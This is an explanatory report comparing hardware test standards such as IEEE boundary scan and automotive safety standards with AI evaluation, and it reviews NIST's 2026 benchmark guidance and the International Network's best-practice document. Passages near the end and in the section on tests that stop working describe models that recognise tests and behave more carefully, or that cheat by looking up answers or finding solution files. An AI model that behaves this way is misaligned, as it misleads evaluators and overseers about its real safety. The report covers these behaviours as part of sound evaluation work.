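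An earlier amendment, IEEE (1993), also followed existing practice. It added two optional instructions that chipmakers had often already built into early products in their own ways. Common names and definitions allowed software to use these instructions automatically. The amendment also corrected errors that developers and users had found in the first release.

### The 2001 and 2013 revisions

IEEE describes the 2001 edition as mainly a housekeeping update that brought ten years of experience into the text. The next revision, which IEEE authorised in September 2008 and approved in February 2013, more than doubled the size of the standard.

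The working group had started with only one big problem, which was that newer chips had programmable pins that somebody had to set up before a test could begin. According to Electronic Design's *IEEE Std. 1149.1*, an article from the test-software company SiliconAid, each solution led to further questions. To automate the set-up, the group needed a way to describe the fields inside a chip's registers and a language for the set-up procedure. It then had to handle parts of a chip that might be switched off during the test, and ready-made circuit blocks from other suppliers.

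The group kept most of this growth from affecting existing users. All the new features in IEEE (2013) are optional, and the group expected chips that met the 2001 edition to meet the new one too, apart from a documentation change for one outdated type of cell. Where the group removed or moved a rule, it left a placeholder so the old numbering still worked.

Compatibility also gave chipmakers little reason to adopt newer editions. XJTAG, a company that sells boundary-scan tools, reports on its help page *IEEE JTAG standards* that most devices on the market follow the 2001 edition or an earlier one. It gives no figures, but it is in a position to know because it has to support its customers' chips. Many chips therefore lack the features added in 2013.

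### Why the standard is inactive

On 21 March 2024 IEEE moved the 2013 edition to "inactive-reserved" status because the working group had not finished a revision within ten years. IEEE gives every standard a ten-year life, with no extensions. Under IEEE's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, the board considers the transfer at the start of the calendar year after the tenth anniversary of approval, in this case 2024.

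IEEE uses a different label, "inactive-withdrawn", when a group votes to retire a standard, and nobody held such a vote on boundary scan. IEEE still sells the 2013 edition, companies can still use it, and work on a replacement can continue. But IEEE no longer reviews the text for accuracy and won't approve new amendments or corrections, so fixes for any errors have to wait for a new edition.

The working group started late. IEEE's *Standard for Test Access Port and Boundary-Scan Architecture* records that IEEE authorised the current revision in June 2022, less than eight months before the tenth anniversary of the 2013 edition. The 2001 revision had taken almost four years from authorisation to approval, and the 2013 revision more than four. Until 2012, IEEE members could take the easier option of voting to reaffirm a standard unchanged, as they did in 2008 for the 2001 edition. IEEE has since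 abolished reaffirmation.

The label "inactive" may still do some damage, because a purchasing department that sees it could easily conclude that the technology is obsolete. The *Meeting Agenda* (2025) of the IEEE's Test Technology Standards Committee includes an action to discuss the word with IEEE staff because it "may negatively impact standards".

### What went into separate standards

The 1990 scope excluded analogue signals, which vary continuously instead of switching between 0 and 1. A boundary cell can't measure a resistor, for example. IEEE approved a separate standard for analogue connections, 1149.4, in June 1999 (IEEE, 2000). XJTAG sees no real-world use of it and expects none. One likely reason is that the extra circuitry takes up space on every chip and may disturb sensitive signals. The standard became inactive in March 2021, but IEEE approved a new edition three and a half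 years later (IEEE, 2024).

Many high-speed connections include a capacitor, which passes a changing signal but blocks a steady one. In an ordinary boundary-scan test, chip A holds a steady value on the wire, so the signal never reaches chip B. IEEE 1149.6, from 2003, uses pulses instead. It also covers differential connections, which carry a signal as the difference between two wires. XJTAG says a large and growing number of devices support the standard. These high-speed connections became common only after 1990, so the first committee could hardly have chosen to postpone them.

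IEEE 1687 covers instruments inside the chip, such as temperature sensors and self-test circuits. A modern chip may contain hundreds of them, from several suppliers. The standard describes a network that connects these instruments to the test port and a way to communicate with each one, but it doesn't define the instruments. IEEE authorised the project in March 2006 and approved the standard in November 2014, according to its *Standard for Access and Control of Instrumentation Embedded within a Semiconductor Device* (2014). Some chipmakers built similar networks before the text was final.

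| Missing from the 1990 core | Where IEEE added it | Years after the core | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable chip descriptions | 1994 amendment, compulsory from 2001 | 5 | Widespread |
| Analogue connections | 1149.4 (1999) | 9 | None seen by XJTAG |
| High-speed connections with capacitors | 1149.6 (2003) | 13 | Large and growing |
| Automatic set-up of complex pins | 1149.1-2013 | 23 | Most devices follow older editions |
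| Instruments inside the chip | 1687 (2014) | 25 | Wide, according to Siemens |

IEEE 1687 also left things out. It assumed that most users would connect through the boundary-scan port and included only a placeholder for other kinds of port. In December 2016, IEEE authorised a project to fill that gap. It authorised the project again in February 2025, more than eight years later, when the *Standard for the Application of Interfaces and Controllers* was still unpublished. Another group is working on analogue instruments.

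### Two languages with one name

Splitting the work also led to two versions of the same language. Both IEEE 1149.1-2013 and IEEE 1687 include a Procedural Description Language (PDL) for describing how to operate test circuitry. The 1149.1 group adapted an early version that was already under development at IEEE, and the 1687 group developed its version differently. Electronic Design warns that engineers have to treat the two as separate languages that share only part of their syntax.

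A company that sells a temperature sensor for use in other firms' chips may therefore have to write the same procedure twice, once for each standard, and toolmakers have to support both versions. Electronic Design suggests that suppliers write both until the industry settles on one standard. This advice suits SiliconAid, which sells tools for both standards, but the company also had members in both working groups and knew the texts well.

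The mismatch arose when IEEE approved the two standards 21 months apart, and it has lasted more than a decade. Siemens' *What's up with the IEEE 1687 and 1149.1 refresh?*, a blog post from June 2023, plays it down as a "slight discrepancy". Siemens also sells test software, and by then it had spent nine years with the chance to work around the differences. Both groups still made removing them a shared aim. Neither has published its revision, and IEEE 1687 became inactive in March 2025.

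A single group writing a combined standard might have avoided this problem, but it would probably have delayed the pin set-up features that the boundary-scan group finished in 2013, because the 1687 project took more than eight years. Closer contact between the groups would have caused less delay, though it takes constant effort. In November 2025 the test standards committee was still considering five options for sharing content between IEEE 1687 and its two extensions.

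### Access security

A test port lets a tester read and change what happens inside a chip, and it can let an attacker do the same. Researchers and hobbyists have used open ports to copy software from consumer devices or get around restrictions on what those devices will run. In *Attacks and Defenses for JTAG* (2010), Kurt Rosenfeld and Ramesh Karri also describe attacks from within the board, in which a malicious chip on the chain reads or alters data meant for another chip.

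Chipmakers added their own protection for the test port. Some permanently disable the port at the end of production, which is simple but makes it harder to investigate a chip that fails later. Others require a password or a cryptographic exchange before the port opens. Rosenfeld and Karri proposed authentication and encryption for the chain. Because these measures came from individual companies and researchers, a buyer can't infer from a chip's conformance to IEEE 1149.1 that its port is protected.

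The revision of IEEE 1687 will touch on the subject. Siemens lists the handling of signals that enter the instrument network from outside, for example from a security block, among the revision's topics. That would help test software work with a locked chip, but it wouldn't require anyone to add a lock. The approved scope of the boundary-scan revision covers loading data into a chip for programming and debugging but doesn't specify who may do so.

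The lack of access security looks more like an oversight than a deferral. A deferral normally leaves some trace, such as an exclusion in the scope clause or a later project, and analogue signals have both. The 1990 scope doesn't exclude access security, and none of the changes that IEEE lists for 1993, 1994, 2001 or 2013 deals with it. The 2001 revision did make it harder to enter test mode by accident, by dropping a rule that the code for EXTEST must be all zeros, so the group had evidently thought about accidental misuse. Deliberate misuse may have seemed remote in the 1980s, when the people with access to a board's test port mostly worked in factories and repair shops.

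On this evidence, the omission in 1990 looks like an oversight. Oversight is a poor explanation for the same omission in 2013, three years after Rosenfeld and Karri's article. A notice at the front of the 2013 edition makes users responsible for "appropriate safety, security, environmental, health, and interference protection practices". IEEE puts such notices in its standards generally, so we can infer little from the wording about what this group discussed. But the group expanded access to the inside of the chip without adding a clause on who should have it, even though it could have known the risk by then.

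### Road vehicles and hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as an airbag that goes off because of a faulty sensor. It sets requirements for both organisations and products, and some parts include numerical targets.

The first edition of ISO 26262, published in 2011, covered only mass-produced passenger cars weighing up to 3,500 kilograms. It left out trucks, buses and motorcycles. It also excluded hazards such as fire and electric shock unless a malfunction caused them directly, and it did not address how well a system performs when it works as designed.

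The 2018 edition extended the standard to trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles and added guidance on semiconductors, but the method stayed the same. Engineers identify what could go wrong if a system malfunctions, rate the risk, and design the system to prevent or control the fault. For the highest risk class, the standard sets a 99 percent target for a measure of how well the design handles single hardware faults that could cause harm. Engineers can calculate this figure because, as with shorts on a circuit board, they have a list of faults to count.

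That method doesn't work for a car that brakes hard because its camera mistakes a pedestrian on a poster for a real one. The camera, computer and brakes may all have worked as designed, so there is no broken part to count, and better protection against faults wouldn't have helped. The weakness is in the design's ability to interpret the road, and no one can list every scene it might misinterpret.

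ISO put these hazards into a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm from a system's limitations and from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too heavily on an assistance feature. Engineers look for situations that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the ones they know about, and search for others through simulation and road driving. They aim to reduce the unknown dangerous situations to an acceptable level. Unlike ISO 26262, which starts from faults that engineers can name, this requires a statistical argument about situations nobody has listed.

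ISO first published this work in January 2019 as a Publicly Available Specification, aimed mainly at emergency braking and driver assistance. The full standard followed in June 2022 and covers all levels of driving automation. Cars with cameras and automatic braking were already on the road in 2011, so for about seven years manufacturers had an ISO standard for faults in these systems but none for their wrong decisions. The 2011 scope clause made this limit clear, but a driver who heard only that a car met the international safety standard would have had no reason to suspect it.

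## Does the hardware experience apply to AI evaluation?

Boundary scan shows well how a committee can organise a standard and extend it later, but it is a poor guide to how much an AI test can prove. This comparison doesn't come from any source. Writers who have looked for lessons in other fields have mostly chosen ones such as medicine, banking and computer security.

### What the tester knows in advance

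An engineer testing a circuit board knows what result each test should give, because the design lists every connection. A hospital has no comparable list of correct replies for its chatbot, because patients can ask anything and doctors may disagree about the best reply. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words, though most are nonsense. Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* gives similar reasons why generative AI is harder to evaluate than older machine-learning systems: it accepts a wide range of inputs, produces varied outputs and has many uses, with effects that range from trivial to serious.

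The lack of a fault model is a bigger problem. Engineers can calculate how many shorts a board test covers because they agree on what a short is. There is no agreed list of the ways a chatbot can give harmful advice. A committee can list categories of harm, as the industry benchmark AILuminate does, but it can't count the possible failures within a category, so it can't say what percentage of them a test covers. Cohn, writing for the OECD, uses "coverage" differently for AI tests, to ask whether the test items are a representative or a biased sample of what the tester wants to measure.

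Sampling gives weaker assurance than counting faults. Suppose one question in a million leads the chatbot to recommend a lethal dose. A test of 3,000 questions drawn at random has about a 0.3 percent chance of including such a question. If hospitals ask the chatbot a million questions a day, it will make the mistake about once a day. Malicious users make this worse because they look for these rare questions.

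ISO 21448, which covers vehicles that work as designed but misinterpret road conditions, is the closest match among hardware standards. Like AI testers, its users have to search for dangerous situations that nobody has listed. But AI testers don't yet share a tradition as car engineers do. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) sorts existing work into several traditions with different goals and methods, so two experts on the same committee may disagree about what a test is for.

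### Tests that stop working

IEEE can publish everything about boundary scan without weakening the test, because a broken solder joint fails whether or not the board's maker knew the test pattern in advance.

AI tests are more fragile than hardware tests. If somebody posts a benchmark's questions and answers online, developers may collect them with other web text and train a model on them, and the model can then score well by recalling the answers. Some benchmark makers add a distinctive string to their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. This works only if developers look for the string and nobody reposts the questions without it.

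A committee could instead publish the method and keep the questions secret. Some organisation would then have to hold the questions, run the test for every developer and replace any questions that leak. Boundary scan has never needed such an organisation. Outsiders would also find the results harder to check.

A model may also behave differently during a test. A chip enters a special mode for boundary scan, but the standard specifies what the chip does in that mode, and the solder joints stay the same. A chatbot has no declared test mode, but it may still respond to signs of a test, such as an invented patient with an unusually tidy medical history, and answer more carefully than it would for a real patient. The test would then make the chatbot look safer than it is, and the score alone wouldn't show by how much. Volkswagen's diesel cars, exposed in 2015, had software that recognised laboratory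 emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model could learn to tell tests from real use during training without anyone intending it.

### Results that expire

Test software still supports chips built to decades-old editions of the boundary-scan standard. A finished chip keeps its wiring, so a test result stays relevant for years. But an AI developer may replace a model within months, and may change its instructions, tools or safeguards before then. A standard for AI testing therefore has to specify which changes require a new test.

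*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how medical regulators have struggled with the same question. The US Food and Drug Administration offers a faster route to market for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. A maker can make many changes to a device, each harmless on its own, until it differs greatly from the one that was tested. The report calls this "predicate creep". One proposal was to exclude predicates more than ten years old, but older devices tend to be simpler, better understood and less likely to be recalled.

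Narayanan and colleagues expect equivalence to be even harder to judge for AI. Nobody can reliably predict what a change in training data or model size will do, and two systems that seemed equivalent before release may behave differently after it. A system can also change while its model stays the same, for example if the hospital lets its chatbot book appointments.

### Revision times and the speed of AI

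The last completed revision of IEEE 1149.1 took about 52 months from authorisation to approval. By comparison, several sources from 2026 estimate that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. These sources include the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The estimates use a measure from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, and counts the length at which a model succeeds either 50 or 80 percent of the time.

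At that rate, 52 months would span 13 doublings, or roughly an 8,200-fold increase. This is the report's own calculation, meant as an illustration, not a forecast. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, for which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives separate estimates for the periods since 2019 and since 2024.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 52 months | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|
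| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 8 | about 270-fold |
| 4 months (several 2026 sources) | 13 | about 8,200-fold |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 18 | more than 200,000-fold |

The measure has other limits. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and it had already estimated one model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. Thirteen doublings from 16 hours would mean tasks that take one person about 65 working years. Narayanan and colleagues report that US workplace safety rules can take 10 to 12 years, which at the same rate would span at least 30 doublings, a billionfold increase. The extrapolation stops being meaningful long before that. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, and a 50 percent success rate would be useless to a hospital. A model that can handle longer tasks isn't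 necessarily more harmful, and it doesn't make every older test obsolete.

Past figures show the same problem without extrapolation. METR puts the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Three years later, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. That is about eight doublings in less time than the boundary-scan revision took. Even the quickest ISO/IEC routes are slow by comparison. At four months per doubling, the 38 weeks of voting and consultation for a full standard span just over two doublings, and the 20 weeks for a Technical Specification just over one.

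A benchmark can stop being useful before a standards committee finishes a single revision. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best system scored about 5 percent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent by September 2026, and Epoch had declared the set saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch corrected errors in June 2026 and issued a version with 43 problems instead of 50. A committee that began a 52-month revision on the day of the launch would still have had more than three years left in September 2026.

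### What writers conclude from other fields

Early choices about testing are hard to scale down or undo, according to Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, a June 2025 post about eight case studies that outside experts wrote for the company. The studies cover civil aviation, cybersecurity, bank stress tests, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Strict testing before a product goes on sale, as in aviation and medicine, gives strong assurance but costs a lot and adapts slowly. Many of these regimes followed well-documented failures and rely on decades of detailed technical standards, which AI doesn't have. Cybersecurity and bank stress testing are more flexible, and regulators there may use results more to learn about risk than to trigger enforcement.

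Work left until after launch may not get done. Amanda Craig Deckard, a policy director at Microsoft, explains in the final episode of the company's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that the emphasis on testing drugs before sale has weakened the work done afterward. Regulators sometimes require further studies of a drug already on the market, but companies don't always carry them out, partly because regulators lack the resources to enforce the requirement. An AI committee that plans to test models first and their real uses later should expect similar pressure. Craig Deckard sees a gap in good practice for testing whole systems, perhaps larger than the gap for testing models.

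Microsoft finds genome editing and nanoscience particularly useful comparisons because their risks, like those of AI, depend on the application. It is hard to set a limit for nanoparticles in general, but easier for those in a particular medicine. The company accepts that no analogy fits perfectly. It calls for clearer definitions of what tests measure, standard methods, and results that people can interpret. It followed the post with a white paper in August 2025 that includes recommendations for policymakers. Microsoft also wants more joint work with governments. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (May 2026) announced agreements with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute to test Microsoft's most advanced models and assess their safeguards. Microsoft sells AI and could gain from flexible rules, so its preference for them deserves more caution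 than the history its experts supplied.

Computer security is a less encouraging precedent than boundary scan, but probably a closer one, since, like AI evaluation, it deals with software, frequent changes and deliberate attacks. Baker's case study for Microsoft, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls sixty years of setting security standards and testing against them "at best a partial success". One of the main attempts was the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", which sorted computer systems into security classes. The government hoped that the whole industry would benefit. But *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (Schneier on Security, 2001) reports that only a few laboratories controlled the testing, that it was expensive, and that the classes suited civilian buyers badly. The government largely abandoned the regime after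 investing heavily in it, as Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

Such failures can make later standards vaguer. Choi (2025) argues in *NIST's Software UnStandards* that NIST tried and failed to standardise software in the 1970s and 1980s, and that its later frameworks avoid concrete metrics. A company can follow such a framework without showing how well its product performs.

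The CSET workshop also raised a problem with standards that do set numbers. An international rule lets the largest banks choose, within a range, how large a buffer to hold against failure. According to a presenter, banks typically choose the riskiest level allowed because it is the most profitable. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that if a standard gives a range and companies profit from one end of it, most will choose that end. If an AI standard let developers test a chatbot with anywhere from 500 to 5,000 questions, many would presumably use 500. The workshop's evidence about standards is stronger than its evidence about current AI, because it took place in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out.

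### Does calling an evaluation a standard mislead people?

A formal standard needs approval from a recognised body, but anyone can publish an evaluation. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and governments do not clearly distinguish the two. They write that evaluators in other fields check products against standards already agreed, while in AI the evaluations come first and take the place of the missing standards.

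The two University of Michigan researchers think this shifts power. A company that writes a test for child safety or election misinformation starts to look like an authority on those subjects, and decisions pass from specialists to AI engineers. Because there is little agreement about which test suits which purpose, a company can also pick the tests that make its product look good.

Abdu and Jacobs rely mostly on public statements. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI benchmarks, calls them "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". In testimony to the US Senate, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compared AI with aircraft and cars, but said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed funding. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation. But in the passage they quote, Amodei calls for research to make sure that "a testing and auditing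 regime is actually effective", which someone who wanted regulation soon could also say.

Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to ensure that standards come before evaluations and that the public interest is represented in both. One objection is that a committee can't standardise a test nobody has tried. Boundary scan supports this, because engineers had worked out how to test wiring before anyone standardised the circuitry. However, everyone involved already agreed that a good board had connections that matched the design. People don't agree on how much harmful advice from a chatbot is tolerable, or on who should decide, and more benchmarks won't settle that. Methods can therefore come before standards, but Abdu and Jacobs have a good case that decisions about goals shouldn't be left to whoever writes the test.

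Another reply is that formal standards are not very democratic either. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that critics have long complained about industry's influence on these standards, and the ISO/IEC rules favour organisations that can spare experts. But an ISO/IEC committee has to answer every comment on its draft, and a company that publishes its own benchmark has no such obligation.

Buyers may be unwilling to wait for agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says the US Defense Department lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses. It proposes a common framework to help the department choose what to buy. A large buyer could use its contracts to make a benchmark binding on its suppliers, without the public deliberation that Abdu and Jacobs want.

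The essay's criticism fits tests written by companies better than it fits TS 42119-2, which went through a formal ISO/IEC ballot. The essay also doesn't measure how often buyers or legislators confuse evaluations with standards.

### What carries over from hardware

The lessons that carry over are mostly about how to write and maintain a standard, and they are this report's own interpretation of the boundary-scan history. The 1990 release had a small core of instructions that every compliant chip had to support. An AI standard could similarly require every tester to record the same few facts, such as the exact version of the chatbot and how many questions it answered.

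The core also needs room for extensions. A report format could include a space for the tools a system used, even before anyone agrees on how to test tool use. But someone has to be responsible for filling it, or it may stay empty for years, as the placeholder for other ports in IEEE 1687 did.

A shared description format would help too, as it did for boundary scan. Computer security is a similar model. In another episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff of the company's AI Red Team points to that field's shared language and understanding of risk. A single group should maintain the format, or AI testers may end up with incompatible formats under the same name, as chip engineers have with the two languages called PDL.

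An exclusion does very little harm if the standard states it. The 1990 release openly excluded analogue signals, so users knew about that gap, unlike the one in access security. A standard for health chatbots could likewise state in its scope clause that it doesn't cover photographs, conversations over several days or booking appointments.

The hardware practice of calculating a test's coverage doesn't apply to AI evaluation. The hospital's tester can't say what share of the chatbot's possible failures a test would catch, and can report only how many questions the chatbot answered, how they were chosen and how many answers were harmful.

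Long revision cycles also don't carry over to AI evaluation, at least for a whole document. Test questions may need replacing within months, while rules for reporting results can last much longer. A rule requiring testers to name the version of FrontierMath they used and the number of problems in it would have remained useful through both its correction and its saturation.

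## What did the first official guidelines on AI evaluation cover?

Two official documents from 2026 set out good practice for testing AI models, mainly through automated benchmark evaluations. NIST released the first as a draft in January, and an international network of government institutes completed the second in July. Both are voluntary guidance, not formal standards. NIST also issued documents that year on statistics, custom-built assessments and how much AI helps people with a task.

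### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

NIST's AI centre, then still called CAISI, released the draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, limits the draft's scope to "a particular type of evaluation: automated benchmark evaluations". This restricts the testing method more than the kind of system. Despite its title, the draft applies to AI agents as well as language models. A hospital could therefore use it to evaluate a chatbot that books appointments, if software can score the bookings.

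NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI. The draft's practices cover setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. There are nine practices, according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026).

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that testers should begin by writing down what they want to measure and how they will use the results. These decisions affect which questions they need. A hospital that wants to pick the best of five chatbots needs questions hard enough that the chatbots score differently. If it wants to know how often one chatbot gives harmful advice, it needs questions like those its patients ask, even if most of those questions are easy.

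The tester then has to decide whether a benchmark suits the task. Smith writes that, according to the draft, benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Calculating a drug dose fits that description. Benchmarks are less suitable for subjective or changing tasks, or for tasks that a person does with the system. Comforting a frightened patient is subjective, and a nurse who uses the chatbot during a shift may correct its mistakes or be misled by them.

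Much of the advice on running tests is about keeping comparisons fair. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), an article on a French-language security site, describes an example budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent that can keep trying for longer often has a higher success rate, so without a limit the most expensive agent might look the most capable. NIST also recommends canary strings, which are distinctive strings that benchmark makers put in their files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably seen the questions in training.

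Testers should also record the settings under which the model produced its answers, including how much reasoning effort they allowed and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's word choices are. A hospital that runs its chatbot with less reasoning effort than the tester allowed may get worse answers from the same model.

NIST's AI 800-2 is a voluntary draft about measurement. DCOD reported it under a headline about NIST "imposing" its first security standards, but the article itself describes the guidelines as preliminary.

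NIST says it started with benchmarks because they are in common use and can help organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources. It accepts that benchmarks can't meet every objective, and it expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation. It also asked commenters when benchmarks are more or less useful than the alternatives.

### Two meanings of a benchmark score

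NIST published AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark results, on 19 February, less than three weeks after the AI 800-2 draft. That was almost certainly too soon to respond to comments on the draft, so the two teams were presumably working in parallel. AI 800-3 is a finished report that proposes a method, not rules for testers.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes two meanings of a model's accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalised accuracy is its performance on all similar questions that could have been in the benchmark.

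Suppose a tester puts 100 health questions to two chatbots, ten times each. Chatbot A always answers the same 80 questions correctly and gets the other 20 wrong. Chatbot B has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly on every try. Both score about 80 percent, but their margins of error differ.

| 95% margin of error | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | none | about 2.5 points either way |
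| Generalised accuracy | about 8 points either way | about 2.5 points either way |

Chatbot A always gives the same answer to a given question, so its score on these 100 questions is exact. But it might get 12 wrong on another 100 similar questions, or 28. Every question is equally hard for chatbot B, so a new set of questions adds no uncertainty, and its score varies only through chance in the individual answers. The tester can make B's result more precise by repeating the same questions, but needs more questions to do the same for A.

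Many testers use a simpler calculation, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. For chatbot A this gives a margin of about 8 points. That margin is right for generalised accuracy but wrong for benchmark accuracy, which has no margin in this case.

The distinction can change a ranking. Suppose chatbot C correctly answers the same 80 questions as A, plus five more, and is just as consistent. C is certainly better on this benchmark. But if the two were equally good at such questions in general, one of them would still win all five of the questions on which they differ about 6 percent of the time by chance. Under the usual 5 percent threshold, the tester couldn't claim that C is better beyond these 100 questions. NIST's *New Report*, which announces AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy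 but not in generalised accuracy.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability *a*, each question has a difficulty *d*, and the log-odds of a correct answer are *a* − *d*. The chance of a correct answer is about 73 percent when ability exceeds difficulty by 1, and about 88 percent when the gap is 2. The method estimates all abilities and difficulties together.

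They tried it on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to the usual methods, with narrower margins of error, but it relies on more assumptions about the data. It also helped to show that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were particularly difficult for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty ratings were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models.

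The method can also distinguish inconsistency from uneven knowledge. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on two sets of problems from another benchmark, one about simple tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. NIST found that the models answered a repeated table question more consistently than a repeated fallacy question, but their results varied more from one table question to another. The table results are therefore closer to chatbot A's pattern, and the fallacy results are closer to chatbot B's.

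None of this improves construct validity. "Similar" means similar to the questions already in the benchmark, so a test made up of exam questions measures only how well a model answers exam questions, however precise the result.

### What commenters wanted

The comment period on AI 800-2 ended on 31 March 2026. NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments, but several commenters published their own, and outsiders are mainly limited to those.

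The clearest objection concerns reliability. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers argue that accuracy isn't enough to describe how well an AI agent works, and they ask NIST to include reliability in the scope of the final version. This might matter to a hospital, for example. Staff could learn which subjects chatbot A gets wrong and not use it for those, but they couldn't do this with chatbot B, because it may answer a question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday.

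The problem grows with the number of steps an agent takes. If an agent has a 95 percent chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes a 20-step task only about 36 percent of the time. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects them.

AI 800-3 had already answered part of this objection, because its method measures how much a model's performance varies on the same question. But average inconsistency is only one aspect of reliability. A hospital would also want to know how bad the worst answers are, and whether a small change in wording changes the answer. NIST's list of open questions in AI measurement includes how to distinguish best-case or worst-case performance from average reliability.

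A coalition of civil rights and civil society groups also responded. Their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) praises NIST for trying to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and offers comments to "strengthen and expand" the work without rejecting benchmark testing itself.

The Box Commons, a little-known organisation, focuses on people who rely on test results for certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. It asks NIST to address evaluations done for certification, to recognise readers without technical training, and to treat the safety of a model's behaviour as a separate subject of evaluation. The first request addresses a practical problem, because the draft is written for people who run tests, but an insurer who sees only the score needs to know what conclusions the score can support.

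The international network's July 2026 document still links to the initial public draft of AI 800-2, so NIST had apparently not finalised the guidelines by then. Neither the Princeton researchers nor the coalition had got the published text changed at that point. It is unclear whether NIST has finalised the guidelines since.

### The International Network's document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later renamed it when they shifted their focus to the science of evaluation.

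In December 2025, CAISI hosted members of the Network and outside experts in San Diego to discuss automated evaluation. NIST (2026) describes the preliminary consensus from that meeting as reflecting many of its own efforts, including the draft AI 800-2. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported on 23 July that the Network had since completed its first guidance document, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The two sets of guidelines agree on much, but because they share an origin, their agreement is weak evidence that independent experts reached the same conclusions.

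The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test other companies' models. It builds on AI 800-2 and repeatedly refers readers to that document for detail. It mainly adds more specific advice on capability elicitation.

Elicitation can produce misleading scores if a tester uses the same questions to adjust the prompts and to report the results. Suppose a tester tries 20 versions of a prompt on 100 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 70 percent. If the scores vary independently by chance, the best version will typically score 78 or 79 percent, and the apparent improvement will be only luck. The Network calls reusing questions in this way one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

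It recommends dividing the questions into three sets that don't overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, which the tester reads closely to see how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 percent of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 percent, which the tester doesn't look at until the tuning is finished.

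Splitting the questions makes the final result less precise. With 1,000 health questions, a tester might keep only 250 for the final evaluation. If the chatbot gave no harmful answers to those 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if it gave none to all 1,000. The Network acknowledges in a footnote that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. A tester could tune on 100 questions and keep nearly 900 for the final evaluation, which would lower the upper limit to about 0.33 percent.

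When a second model scores the answers, testers should check a representative sample of its scores against human judgement. They should run the test several times, report the uncertainty and record all inputs and outputs, including the scoring model's output. They should also record whether the tested model's safeguards were on.

Some of the advice covers ways a model can score well without doing the task, such as searching for the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. Testers can cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it, and use software to search the records for signs of cheating. A model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour is harder to deal with. The Network wants testers to report any case in which the model mentions being tested, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Nobody yet has an established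 way to measure this unstated recognition.

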